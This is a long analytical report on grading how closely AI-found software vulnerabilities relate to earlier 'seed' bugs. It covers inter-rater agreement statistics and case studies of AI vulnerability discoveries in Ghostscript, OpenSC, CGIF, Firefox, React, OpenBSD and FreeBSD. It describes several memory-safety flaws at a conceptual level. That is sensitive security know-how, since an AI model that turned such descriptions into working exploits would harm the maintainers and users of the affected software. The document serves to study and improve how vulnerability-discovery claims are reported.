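The other-path bug gets a 0, the copied-function bug a 1 and the next-door bug a 4. The FreeBSD flaw gets "1, other project" when compared with the one in MIT Kerberos, because the same check would have worked in both with minor changes. The audio player's bug is harder to grade. It gets a 1 if the same length check works there with new names, but a 2 if the player has to handle oversized packets in its own way.

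### Grading the SQLite and ksmbd pairs

The SQLite flaw gets no grade under the fifth rule, because the Big Sleep team described the seed as a code change and did not identify a vulnerability in it. Raters can report only the flaw's location, which is a different module of the same project.

A rater might object that the agent did guess that the older code matched parts of a query to the wrong index numbers. If that guess counts as the seed's root cause, both mistakes involve a wrong index, and a 3 is defensible. Another rater could reply that the found bug came from a missing check for the −1 marker, which is unrelated to that guess, and give a 4. Careful raters could therefore choose a 3, a 4 or no grade.

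The ksmbd case had no designated seed, so raters would compare the logoff bug with the login bug that Heelan already knew about. The grade depends on how they describe the login bug:

| Root cause of the login bug | Grade for the logoff bug |
|---|---|
| The server keeps a reference to memory it has freed | 3, because the logoff code already clears the reference and lacks a different safeguard |
| The server frees the user object while something can still use it | 2, because both bugs lack protection against this, but the known fix doesn't work for the logoff bug |
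| The server frees the object without checking whether another connection is using it | 0, because one change to how the server keeps the object would correct this mistake in both places |

The first rule excludes the last description because Heelan learned of that mistake only from o3's report of the logoff bug. The other two descriptions are fair, and under the fourth rule the rating is "2, same file", with a 3 recorded as the alternative.

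In both cases the raters disagree about the seed's root cause before they grade, so adding grades or defining them more precisely would do little to help. Having the raters agree on the root cause first and then grade separately would probably help more, but their agreement on the grades would no longer cover that first step, which is the hardest part of the judgment.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters independently grade 40 pairs of bugs on a simpler scale of near, middle and far:

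| | Second rater: near | Second rater: middle | Second rater: far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: near | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| First rater: middle | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| First rater: far | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 11 | 40 |

They gave the same grade to 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 pairs, so their raw agreement is 27/40 = 0.675. But two people who graded at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

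κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave each grade equally often as they actually did, but at random. Here *P*ₑ is (14 × 14 + 15 × 15 + 11 × 11) / 40² ≈ 0.339, so κ = (0.675 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) ≈ 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

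El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, treat kappa values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. These thresholds are conventions, and a small sample can leave it unclear which category the agreement falls in. With 40 pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.29 to 0.73, so the raters' true agreement could be anywhere from inadequate to good.

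Ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between near and far no more than one between near and middle. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close grades. With linear weights on a three-grade scale, a difference of one grade gets half credit and a difference of two gets none. The raters differed by one grade on 12 pairs, so their weighted agreement is (27 + 6) / 40 = 0.825. The same weights raise the agreement expected by chance to 0.573, so the weighted kappa is (0.825 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) ≈ 0.59.

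Another common version uses squared differences, so a one-grade difference counts a quarter as much as a two-grade difference, and gives a kappa of 0.68. The same 40 pairs can produce a kappa of 0.51, 0.59 or 0.68, so anyone who reports a weighted kappa should name the weights. Linear weights also assume that the grades are equally spaced, although the rubric only ranks them.

Agreement scores also depend on how chance agreement is estimated. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), two people sorted 100 security advisories into categories of risk for software that uses language models. Their kappa was 0.76, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to uneven use of the categories, was 0.95 for the same labels. Publishing the full table of grades lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

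### Code clones

Apparently no one has measured how well raters agree on a bug's distance from its seed vulnerability, so the best evidence comes from similar judgments. One of the closest is deciding whether two pieces of code are clones.

Kapser, Anderson and colleagues (2007), in *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment*, had eight clone researchers at a workshop judge 20 pairs of code fragments from PostgreSQL, a database system. A detection tool had flagged each pair as a possible clone, and the researchers privately answered yes or no to whether it was one, using their own definitions. At least seven of the eight agreed on only half of the pairs, and at least six agreed on 65%. With coin flips, seven or more would have agreed on about 7% of the pairs, so the researchers agreed more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for a reliable measurement.

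In the discussion afterwards, the raters found that they had all noticed the same features but drawn opposite conclusions. Some had rejected a pair because the code was idiomatic (a standard way of writing something), and others had accepted a pair for the same reason. Kapser and colleagues thought that requiring a yes or no might have exaggerated the differences, and suggested trying a scale with several points.

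A more specific question did not solve the problem in *Raters' Reliability in Clone Benchmarks Construction* (Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues, 2017). Four of the paper's authors judged 534 pairs from two Java projects without knowing what the study was testing. For each project, one rater was a main developer and the other three were outsiders. The raters decided whether knowing about each clone would be useful for restructuring the code or for keeping the copies consistent.

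Kappa among the outsiders was −0.12 for one project and −0.05 for the other, slightly worse than chance. Individual outsiders agreed better with the developer, with kappas from 0.09 to 0.42. On both projects, the outsiders' majority vote agreed with the developer more than any individual outsider did, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.44. Charpentier and colleagues had hidden 59 repeated pairs in the sample. The developer changed one answer on the repeats, while the outsiders each changed between 3 and 11.

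These results are a reason for caution about any rubric, but they probably underestimate how well a good one could work. The raters had no training and no written rules for difficult cases, and the question combined two purposes. All the raters said restructuring was easier to judge, because keeping copies consistent requires deeper knowledge of the code. Raters of seed distance would face the same difficulty, since few people know both the seed's program and the found bug's program well.

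### Defect types and weakness labels

Raters agree much more when they choose from defined categories. El Emam and Wieczorek studied code inspections at a German company, where two inspectors read the same code separately and sorted the defects into types such as "Interface", "Checking" and "Memory". Kappa was 0.66 for one pair of inspectors and 0.82 for another.

Those figures include only the defects that both inspectors had found, 99 of 432 for one pair and 41 of 173 for the other. Defects that two people notice independently may well be easier to classify. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated how the inspectors would have labeled the rest, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. They also found that one pair had trouble separating "Data" from "Assignment". Merging these two types raised that pair's kappa from 0.66 to 0.73, which suggests that a rubric can be improved by clarifying or merging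 the two grades that raters confuse most.

Raters can agree almost perfectly when the task is narrow. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), two people decided whether each weakness on a fixed list was present in short programs, and their kappa was 0.96. Identifying the commit that introduced a flaw is harder. For *VICBench* (2026), two people searched the histories of 100 vulnerabilities for that commit and chose the same one in 71 cases. Kappa was also 0.71, because two people choosing from often thousands of commits would rarely agree by chance.

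CWE labels come closest to the root-cause judgment in the rubric. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an AI tool that reads a vulnerability's description, patch and code and then chooses a CWE entry. They compared its choices with the National Vulnerability Database's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities:

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The tool and the database chose the same label | 49.7% |
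| The labels differed, but the database's label was defensible | 31.4% |
| The evidence contradicted the database's label | 3.6% |
| The database was right and the tool was wrong | 15.3% |

This compares a tool's output with existing labels, so it doesn't measure agreement between people. A second AI tool decided which differences were defensible, and it was right in 90% of test cases. Even so, the high share of defensible alternatives is a problem for grade 3 of the rubric, which depends on whether one CWE entry fits both mistakes. Two raters could choose different entries for the same bug without either being wrong.

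The team reviewed 564 labels that the tool had flagged as contradicting the evidence and confirmed that 434 were wrong. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption required to be unique, which could expose a secret key. The database had labeled this as exposure of sensitive information, which describes the result rather than the flaw. Accuracy varied more between the organizations that assigned the labels than between years, projects or programming languages.

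Two of the paper's authors also independently judged 100 labels as correct, wrong or wrongly disputed by the tool. Their kappa was 0.84, which is excellent by the usual thresholds, but the team had chosen cases where it had already confirmed whether the database's label was right, so the sample probably contained few borderline ones.

### Severity ratings

CVSS is a good test of how far written rules can bring raters into agreement, because it has official definitions, a user guide and worked examples. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 people who use CVSS at work rate four vulnerabilities each. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% called it local. Participants also split roughly 60 to 40 on "Scope", a rating of whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, for every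 vulnerability on which the researchers examined it.

The study also has a real example of how the distance between ratings affects a measure of agreement. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which, like weighted kappa, penalizes large differences more than small ones. It was 0.33 for the Chrome flaw, where participants split between "network" and "local", which are two steps apart on the scale. Another flaw had a similar split, with about 60% choosing "network" and nearly 30% choosing "adjacent" (a nearby network), but its coefficient was 0.75 because those ratings are only one step apart.

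Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of their vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave a different severity level to at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Two people can't be expected to agree more often than one person agrees with themselves, so a test of any rubric should have raters score some pairs twice.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of raters had never read them. The guidance on difficult cases was also scattered across three documents. A distance rubric should therefore fit on one page, with the tie-break rules next to the grades.

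Raters can learn to agree by calibrating their scoring. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how well models understand web attacks. Weighted kappas for the experts' total scores were initially between 0.22 and 0.41, and rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 after calibration. The paper cautions that agreement reached by resolving disputed cases is not the same as independent reliability. When a fourth expert checked the scores, a similar measure was still high, at 0.85, which is better evidence that someone new could apply the standard.

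### Anthropic's reviewed reports

Carlini and colleagues report much higher agreement for severity ratings by Claude Mythos Preview. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. They gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Both figures are raw agreement, which can be high by chance when most cases belong to the same level. Anthropic sent its highest-severity bugs to the contractors, so the ratings were probably concentrated at the top of the scale. If both sides had spread their ratings evenly over four levels, they would have agreed on 25% by chance, and 89% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.85. But if both had rated 90% of the reports "high" and the rest "critical", chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.39. Every pair of ratings would then also be within one level, simply because "high" and "critical"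 are adjacent. The contractors' agreement would be even weaker evidence if they saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

Agreement was lower in larger samples. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's program for securing important software with Mythos Preview, covers 1,752 findings in open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, confirmed that 1,587 were real vulnerabilities but rated only 1,094 of those (69%) high or critical. This test is easier than an exact match because it doesn't distinguish high from critical.

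The software's maintainers were harsher still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Given those totals, the two could have agreed on whether a finding belonged in the top two levels for at most about 60% of the findings, and kappa can't have been above 0.18. Maintainers know their own software best, but they may prefer a lower rating. Garrity suspects that Claude received only generic instructions for judging severity, and complains that the ledger doesn't include the CVSS ratings that would explain the gap.

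The gap also runs in one direction, which kappa does not show. A company grading seed distance could agree reasonably well with outside raters and still place its own discoveries one step farther from the seed whenever the two disagreed. A comparison should therefore include the average difference between the two sides as well as kappa.

### Language models as raters

Language models could grade many more pairs than people could, and recent studies suggest they are good at the simplest part of the task. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether reported findings matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security judged 50 of the findings without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the model on 48. In the other two cases, the model had wrongly rejected a match. The researchers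 then checked every match the model had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake.

*CheckerBench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5 with the majority vote of three people on 600 yes-or-no judgments about tools that search code for flaws. The model and the majority agreed on 92.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa works out to between 0.76 and 0.86 for each of the six sets of 100 judgments. The three people disagreed among themselves on 57 of the 600, so some of the model's disagreement with the majority came from cases that were hard for people too.

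Results for choosing a root cause are more mixed. *FORGE* (2025) used a language model to assign CWE categories to flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. On a sample of 96, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.87 between the system and human experts. When Nong and colleagues gave models a single prompt and a choice of 842 CWE entries, GPT-5.4-mini was right 46% of the time and Claude 4.6 Opus 74%. Their own tool reached 85% by gathering more evidence and comparing candidates one at a time. The test contained only vulnerabilities whose labels two people had found clearly correct, so all three would probably do worse on ambiguous ones.

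*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that LLMs do poorly at classifying what people write about security. That task is less similar to grading bugs, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that judges code well can also interpret a vague advisory.

None of these studies had a model grade pairs of bugs on an ordered distance scale, and the people who labeled INFRASCOPE's reports did not grade distance either. Deciding whether a finding is the known vulnerability only separates grade 0 from the others, whereas the difficult choice in the ksmbd case was between a 2 and a 3. A proper test would give people and several models the same pairs, evidence and rubric. Running one model several times would not replace independent raters, because the model could make the same error about the seed in every run.

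## What published AI discoveries say about their seeds

Measuring how far a discovered bug lies from its seed requires knowing the seed. Companies that announce AI discoveries usually describe the bug they found, but they seldom say where the search started and almost never say how closely the bug is related to its seed. Google's Big Sleep team was unusually explicit when it called its SQLite flaw only loosely related to the seed commit.

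### A seed that the model chose

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model the latest version of each project and ordinary debugging and fuzzing tools, with no instructions on how to use them. They described three of the bugs in detail, and only the Ghostscript bug had a seed.

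Claude first fuzzed Ghostscript and then read its code, but found little. It then searched the project's commit history and quickly found an old security fix. According to Cyber Security News, the fix concerned bounds checking for the stack in font-handling code. Claude worked out what the fix had changed, looked for other calls to the same function, and found one that developers had left unprotected. It then built a file that crashed the program.

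This is ordinary variant analysis. Carlini and colleagues state the bug's relation to its seed fairly clearly when they write that Claude was looking for "potentially similar vulnerabilities that were left unpatched".

On the illustrative root-cause rubric, the bug is either a 0 or a 1. Looking for other callers makes sense only if the old fix had left the function itself unprotected, as in the win32k case. The grade is 1 if the original mistake was one caller's missing check, which the second caller repeated. If the mistake was leaving the check to the callers, the grade is 0, because a single check inside the function would have removed both bugs. The rubric's tie-break rule gives a 0, with the 1 recorded as an alternative. One of the three bugs Anthropic picked to demonstrate the model's abilities may therefore be the seed itself, reached by another path. It was still worth finding, because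 the people who wrote the original fix had missed it.

*OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, identified the apparent fixes for all three bugs. None of the bugs seemed to have a CVE identifier at the time, so a search of CVE records would have missed them. The Ghostscript fix refers to a bug report that isn't public, so outsiders could compare the old and new fixes line by line but couldn't read what the maintainers thought the cause was.

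News coverage obscured how the discovered bug was related to its seed. The Hacker News (2026) mentioned that Claude had searched the commit history, but not that the useful commit fixed a similar flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* got the order wrong, reporting that Claude discovered the flaw and then checked whether a similar bug existed elsewhere. In Anthropic's account, developers had already fixed the first flaw, and Claude discovered the similar one.

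### Searches that started from an idea

The other two February bugs had no seed vulnerability. One was in OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards. After fuzzing and manual reading had failed there too, Claude searched the code for calls to functions that often cause vulnerabilities, such as `strcat`, which appends one piece of text to another without checking that the result fits. Claude found several `strcat` calls in a row and recognized that they could overflow the memory set aside for the result. Existing fuzzers had rarely reached that code because many conditions had to hold first.

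Claude started from a class of mistake, much as o3 did when Heelan told it to look for use-after-free bugs, but Claude chose the class itself, so there is no designated seed to measure from. Anthropic doesn't name the nearest known bug, but its root cause is almost certainly similar, because unchecked text copying is one of the oldest mistakes in C. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists another OpenSC flaw that may be a close relative, an unchecked copy into a 32-byte area of memory, but doesn't link the two. Both bugs come from a missing length check, so raters would probably give the pair a 1 or a 2.

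CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original when it set aside memory for the output. It nearly always is, but GIF's compression method, LZW, builds a table of repeated patterns and adds a special marker to the output when the table fills up. The compressed data can then be larger than the original and overflow the memory.

The CGIF bug may be the most original of the three, but Carlini and colleagues were impressed mainly by how Claude proved that the bug was real, and most of their account concerns the proof. Claude's knowledge of LZW explains how it triggered the flaw, but leaves open what first drew its attention to the size assumption and whether another program had already made the same mistake.

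### Old and new bugs in Firefox

Anthropic's work on Firefox produced sets of old and new bugs, nearly everything needed to compare the two. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, first collected past Firefox CVEs and tested whether Claude could find them in older versions of the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 found a high percentage, but the team couldn't rule out that some had been in its training data, so they asked it to look for new bugs in the current version.

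The team started with the browser's JavaScript engine, where Claude reported a use-after-free within twenty minutes. By the end of the project, Claude had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports. The work yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

Ben Asher and colleagues used the old CVEs to test the model. They don't describe giving them to the model in the runs that found the new bugs, so the CVEs probably weren't seeds. They would still work very well as the known set, because they come from the same program and the team had already gathered them. If most of the 22 new bugs repeated mistakes from that set, this would suggest that the model is very thorough at finding variants. There would be much stronger evidence that it can find unfamiliar flaws if few of them did.

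Ben Asher and colleagues don't compare the new bugs with the known ones. They say the new bugs "by definition, can't have been reported before", but like other zero-days, these could still be close relatives of known bugs.

An outsider could do much of the comparison using Mozilla's published fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) mentions, in describing its tests on Firefox, that Mozilla publishes fixes in a public source repository but can keep the matching bug tickets restricted. The fixes are enough to grade location and usually to judge root cause, but they don't show what the model had been reading when it found each bug.

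### New React bugs found while studying an old one

A maintainer gave the best public statement of how a discovered bug relates to its seed. In December 2025, the team behind React, a popular library for building websites, disclosed React2Shell, a critical flaw that let attackers run code on other people's servers. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, tried to reproduce it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents, which makes React2Shell the seed.

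OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the search. MacPherson first asked the model to read the patch and identify the flaw it fixed, then prompted it many more times, but neither approach worked. MacPherson then guided it through setting up a test system, considering where an attacker might get in, and fuzzing the system with malformed inputs. During this work the model came across odd behavior that led to a new discovery.

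OpenAI is less clear about how much the model found. It introduces the story with the three vulnerabilities that React published on December 11 and concludes that the process led to "previously unknown vulnerabilities". But React (2025) credits MacPherson with only one, a flaw that could expose a server's source code. Two other researchers reported flaws that could make a server hang, and the React team found a missed case itself. OpenAI also mentions just one vulnerability near the top of its announcement, but a reader who skipped that sentence could easily credit the model with all three.

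React gives enough information to grade most of the distance between React2Shell and the source-code flaw:

- The two flaws are in the same packages and versions.
- The React2Shell patch still stops the original attack, but versions with that patch remain vulnerable to the new flaw. By the fix test they are separate bugs.
- Attackers reach the new flaw by sending a request to a server function, but it doesn't let them run code. It reveals source code, and only if a server function converts one of its arguments into text.

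The bugs are therefore close in the code, but an attacker gains very different things from them. Their root causes are harder to compare. The React team explains that researchers examine "adjacent code paths" after a critical disclosure to see whether they can get around the fix. This describes how people search, but it doesn't show that the programmers made similar mistakes. Raters would have to compare the patches to determine that.

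React's first fix for the server-hanging flaws was incomplete, so the team issued a second identifier the same day and another in January 2026 for further cases. At least the first of these follow-ups was much closer to its predecessor than the source-code flaw was to React2Shell. React presents the source-code flaw and all the server-hanging flaws as follow-up vulnerabilities.

### Benchmarks that supply a known bug

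Benchmarks often give an agent a known bug and score only whether it reproduces that bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. In the main task, an agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. It succeeds only if it writes an input that crashes this code but not the patched version.

In 759 cases, an agent's input crashed the patched version too. Wang and colleagues investigated these failures:

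| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the input still crash the latest version? | 35 inputs did, and the team traced them to nine new vulnerabilities |
| Does the crash on the patched version have the same cause as the original flaw? | In 18 cases it did, so the patch was incomplete |

The nine new vulnerabilities had existed for at least 969 days on average. This work applies the fix test on a large scale and goes further than the PAGENT study, which left 32 similar crashes unexplained. But its search for incomplete patches may well have missed others whose crashes looked different, because the team used software to compare crash reports and inspected only the very similar ones by hand.

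The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 17 incomplete patches and ten new vulnerabilities. Both pairs add up to 27, so the team may have moved one case between the groups. A likely candidate is the incomplete patch that still affected the latest version, because it fits both descriptions.

The other 724 inputs crashed the patched version but not the latest one. In most of these cases, developers had presumably fixed the flaw in the meantime. The agent had triggered a different bug from its seed, one that somebody else already knew about or would soon discover.

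Wang and colleagues' headline count of 34 new vulnerabilities includes nine that agents found after being given a description of another vulnerability, the seed. Agents found the other 25 in runs on 431 projects with no description, so these have no designated seed. Wang and colleagues count the nine as different from their seeds but don't grade how different they are.

CyberGym also allows a rough calculation of seed benefit, because the team ran GPT-4.1 both with and without the bug descriptions. It reproduced 9.4% of the bugs with a description and 3.5% with only the code, a benefit of log₂(9.4 / 3.5) ≈ 1.4 bits. For the 142 bugs disclosed after the model's training data ended, it succeeded 8 times with the description and 5 times without, a benefit of about 0.7 bits. These figures are averages over many bugs, and the second depends on very few successes. The "seed" was also a description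 of the target bug itself, so it's surprising that it didn't help more. The hard part was probably writing an input that reached the flaw. GPT-4.1 is also weak by current standards. By late 2025, according to Ben Asher and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every CyberGym task.

AI companies have adopted CyberGym as a standard test. Wang and colleagues note that its scores appear in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's abilities and risks, for Claude, Kimi and GLM models. Like HoF-Bench, CyberGym counts an attempt as a failure if the agent finds a new bug but misses the assigned one. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 vulnerabilities and also tests whether agents can discover and patch flaws.

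Xiao and colleagues were even stricter. They gave models the public patches for 18 Firefox flaws and asked for inputs that triggered them, counting only crashes that the patch prevented. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 14. The researchers ran models up to 50 times on each patch and did not count anything else those runs turned up. In a similar test on Windows, an AI grader checked that each full attack exploited the assigned flaw "rather than an unrelated bug".

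### Mythos Preview and the missing seeds

The prompt for Claude Mythos Preview's searches in April 2026 contained no seed, but it did include a hint about where to look. Carlini and colleagues had Claude rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. They told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the highest rated. Assigning different files kept the agents from finding the same bug hundreds of times, but it also gave each agent some of the information that a seed from the same file would have.

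The team described three discoveries in detail and several more in passing. One of the three was the FFmpeg flaw, in which a marker collided with a real slice number. Another was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has received. It checked the end of each range that the other computer acknowledged, but not the start. An invalid start could make a comparison overflow, and OpenBSD would then delete the only gap in the list and try to attach a new one to it.

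Carlini and colleagues don't name a known bug related to this flaw. To find one, an outsider would first have to choose the missing check, the comparison that can overflow, or the code that adds to an empty list as the root cause. Each could have a different nearest known bug.

The third discovery was a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. The developers hadn't fixed the bug yet, so Anthropic withheld the product's name and published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a code that lets people confirm later that the details haven't changed. Withholding them was responsible, but outsiders can't measure how far the bug lies from its seed until Anthropic publishes them.

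Of the Mythos discoveries discussed so far, only the FreeBSD flaw has a documented close precedent, the 2007 flaw in MIT Kerberos. The two have similar root causes and can be exploited in similar ways. According to the Zero Day Initiative and FreeBSD, both let a remote attacker run code without logging in. FreeBSD's fix includes a reference to the commit that introduced the flaw. Developers already record such origins, but only within their own project.

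Anthropic also gives no success rate for finding any particular bug. It ran about a thousand searches on OpenBSD for under $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws. But those searches covered different files, so they don't show how often the model would find the same flaw again. Anthropic also had no seeded runs to compare them with.

### What companies grade instead

Anthropic uses an ordered scale to measure the severity of crashes, not their distance from a seed vulnerability. Its researchers regularly run models on about a thousand open-source projects and grade the worst crash at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is complete control over the program's execution. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

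These tiers measure exploitation and don't depend on any earlier bug. A near-copy of a published flaw could reach tier 5, while a bug unlike any known one might only crash the program. The FreeBSD flaw would probably rank near the top, even though it is close to the Kerberos bug.

Severity, the other common grade, also has reliability problems. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had mismatched severity ratings, 13 of them too high.

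Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of each bug record, including the project, type of bug, location, severity, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw. The records have no field for the prompt, a seed or a related earlier bug. The dashboard marks duplicates of Anthropic's other findings and of known issues, so it can show that a bug is at distance zero from another, but not that it is close to one.

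Even recognizing duplicates is difficult at this scale. Three of the dashboard's totals fell in November 2026, mainly because Anthropic found that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. In an earlier review, Garrity counted 18 published findings that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one example from VulnCheck, AISLE, another company that uses AI to search for vulnerabilities, had found and fixed the bug well before Anthropic reported it. Such a duplicate doesn't show that the model copied anybody, because reports often wait for human review and the model may have found the bug first.

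Bug type is too coarse to show how closely bugs are related. In November the dashboard listed 95 CVE records by name, and 45 of them were out-of-bounds writes. Three projects, wolfSSL, FreeRDP and LibreOffice, accounted for 37 of the 95. Many of these bugs could be closely related, or they could share little beyond the project or the label. Separate CVE identifiers don't reliably indicate separate bugs either, because at least four findings each had two CVE records.

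The individual records are more useful when they include the fix. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QPYFFTMS · osgeo/gdal* concerns a flaw in GDAL, a library for map data. According to Claude's report, the type of crash can't be determined from its log, but the fix is much clearer. GDAL limited how many entries it would write, but compared the number of entries with the size of the memory area in bytes. Each entry takes four bytes, so the limit was four times too high. The dashboard also lists a LibreOffice flaw whose title refers to a limit "compared against double the array size". Programmers may have made nearly the same mistake in these two unrelated projects, but someone has to read both records to notice.

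Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* covers six overflows that Mythos Preview found in Ghostscript. Trail of Bits reported them together because their instructions and test files had the same format, not because the bugs were similar. Two of the overflows are 47 lines apart in `gstype2.c`, which handles fonts. The flaw from February also involved font handling, and Malcolm had already identified its public fix by the time Anthropic logged this batch in late March. The report names no seed or earlier bug, so the only way to find out whether the new flaws resemble the February one is to compare the code.

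### Showcased bugs and the full set

The bugs that companies describe are a poor sample of what their models find. Anthropic chose its three February examples because it believed they showed "the unique advantages LLMs have over other tools". That favors bugs with an interesting line of reasoning over routine ones, such as another missing length check in the same file. One of the three started from a past fix, but this is very weak evidence about the other 500. Even if Anthropic had picked the three at random, the share of all the bugs that started from a past fix could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

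The April examples were also limited to bugs that developers had fully patched, because Anthropic could not safely give details of the others. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Bugs that developers fix quickly may be unusually serious or unusually easy to repair. A bug that closely resembles an old one might be among the easiest, because maintainers can adapt the existing fix. Schneier calls the published examples "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". By November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, still only about 12%.

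Results in a single project can be quite different from the showcased discoveries. Garrity recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

Showcases probably make discoveries look farther from known bugs than they typically are, because bugs that repeat familiar mistakes are less interesting to write about. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the Ghostscript and FreeBSD bugs were both showcase examples and both turned out to have very close relatives. The full set of discoveries could contain a larger or smaller share of such bugs, and the public records don't include enough about seeds to tell.

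| Case | Starting point | Relation that somebody stated | What an outsider could grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostscript, February 2026 | A past fix that the model chose | A similar flaw at another call to the same function | Code and root cause, by comparing the two fixes |
| OpenSC | A class of risky functions that the model chose | None | Distance to the nearest known bug, using the public fix |
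| CGIF | No seed described | None | Distance to the nearest known bug, using the public fix |
| Firefox | No seed described, though the model had reproduced old CVEs in earlier tests | None | Code and root cause, by comparing the new fixes with the old CVEs |
| React source-code flaw | React2Shell, which the researcher chose | Same packages and versions; the seed's patch doesn't remove it | Code, exploitation and the fix test; root cause by comparing patches |
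| CyberGym, nine new vulnerabilities | A description of another bug | A different flaw | Code and root cause, once the details are public |
| CyberGym, 18 incomplete patches | A description of the original bug | Same root cause | Already graded, at distance zero |
| OpenBSD and FFmpeg | One file per agent, with no seed | None | Distance to the nearest known bug, after choosing a root cause |
| FreeBSD | One file per agent, with no seed | None | All three distances to the MIT Kerberos flaw |
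| Virtual machine monitor | One file per agent, with no seed | None | Nothing until Anthropic publishes the details |
| Other findings on Anthropic's dashboard | Not recorded | Exact duplicates only | Distance to the nearest known bug, where the fix is public |

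## How a discovery claim could report the distance

A company that announces an AI discovery usually has the prompt, the logs and the details of the bug, so it could report most of what outsiders have had to guess. The form below is an untested proposal. Each field addresses a problem that has come up with real claims.

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Material | Everything the searcher received or opened, such as the prompt, files, hints and past fixes |
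| Designated seed | The bug or fix from which the search started, or "none" |
| Nearest known bug | The bug, the known set, a cutoff date and the effort spent searching |
| Distances | Separate grades for code, root cause and exploitation |
| Graders | Who they were, whether they knew about the claim, and how well they agreed |
| Success rates | Runs and successes, with the seed and without it |
| Spread | Grades for all the findings, or for a random sample |

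### Reasons for the fields

Material and seed are separate fields because a searcher can get a lot of help without a seed. Each Mythos Preview agent received one file to focus on, and Heelan told o3 which class of bug to look for. The material should include any fixes an agent opened on its own, since an agent can find its own seed, as Claude did in Ghostscript's history. If there was no seed, the field should say "none", because an empty field could also mean that nobody recorded the seed.

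The form should include the nearest known bug even if there was no seed. The FreeBSD flaw had no seed, but a nearly identical flaw had been public since 2007. A claim that nothing similar was known is only as reliable as the search behind it, so the form should also state which known bugs the search covered and how much effort went into it. The cutoff date for known bugs should be the date of the discovery.

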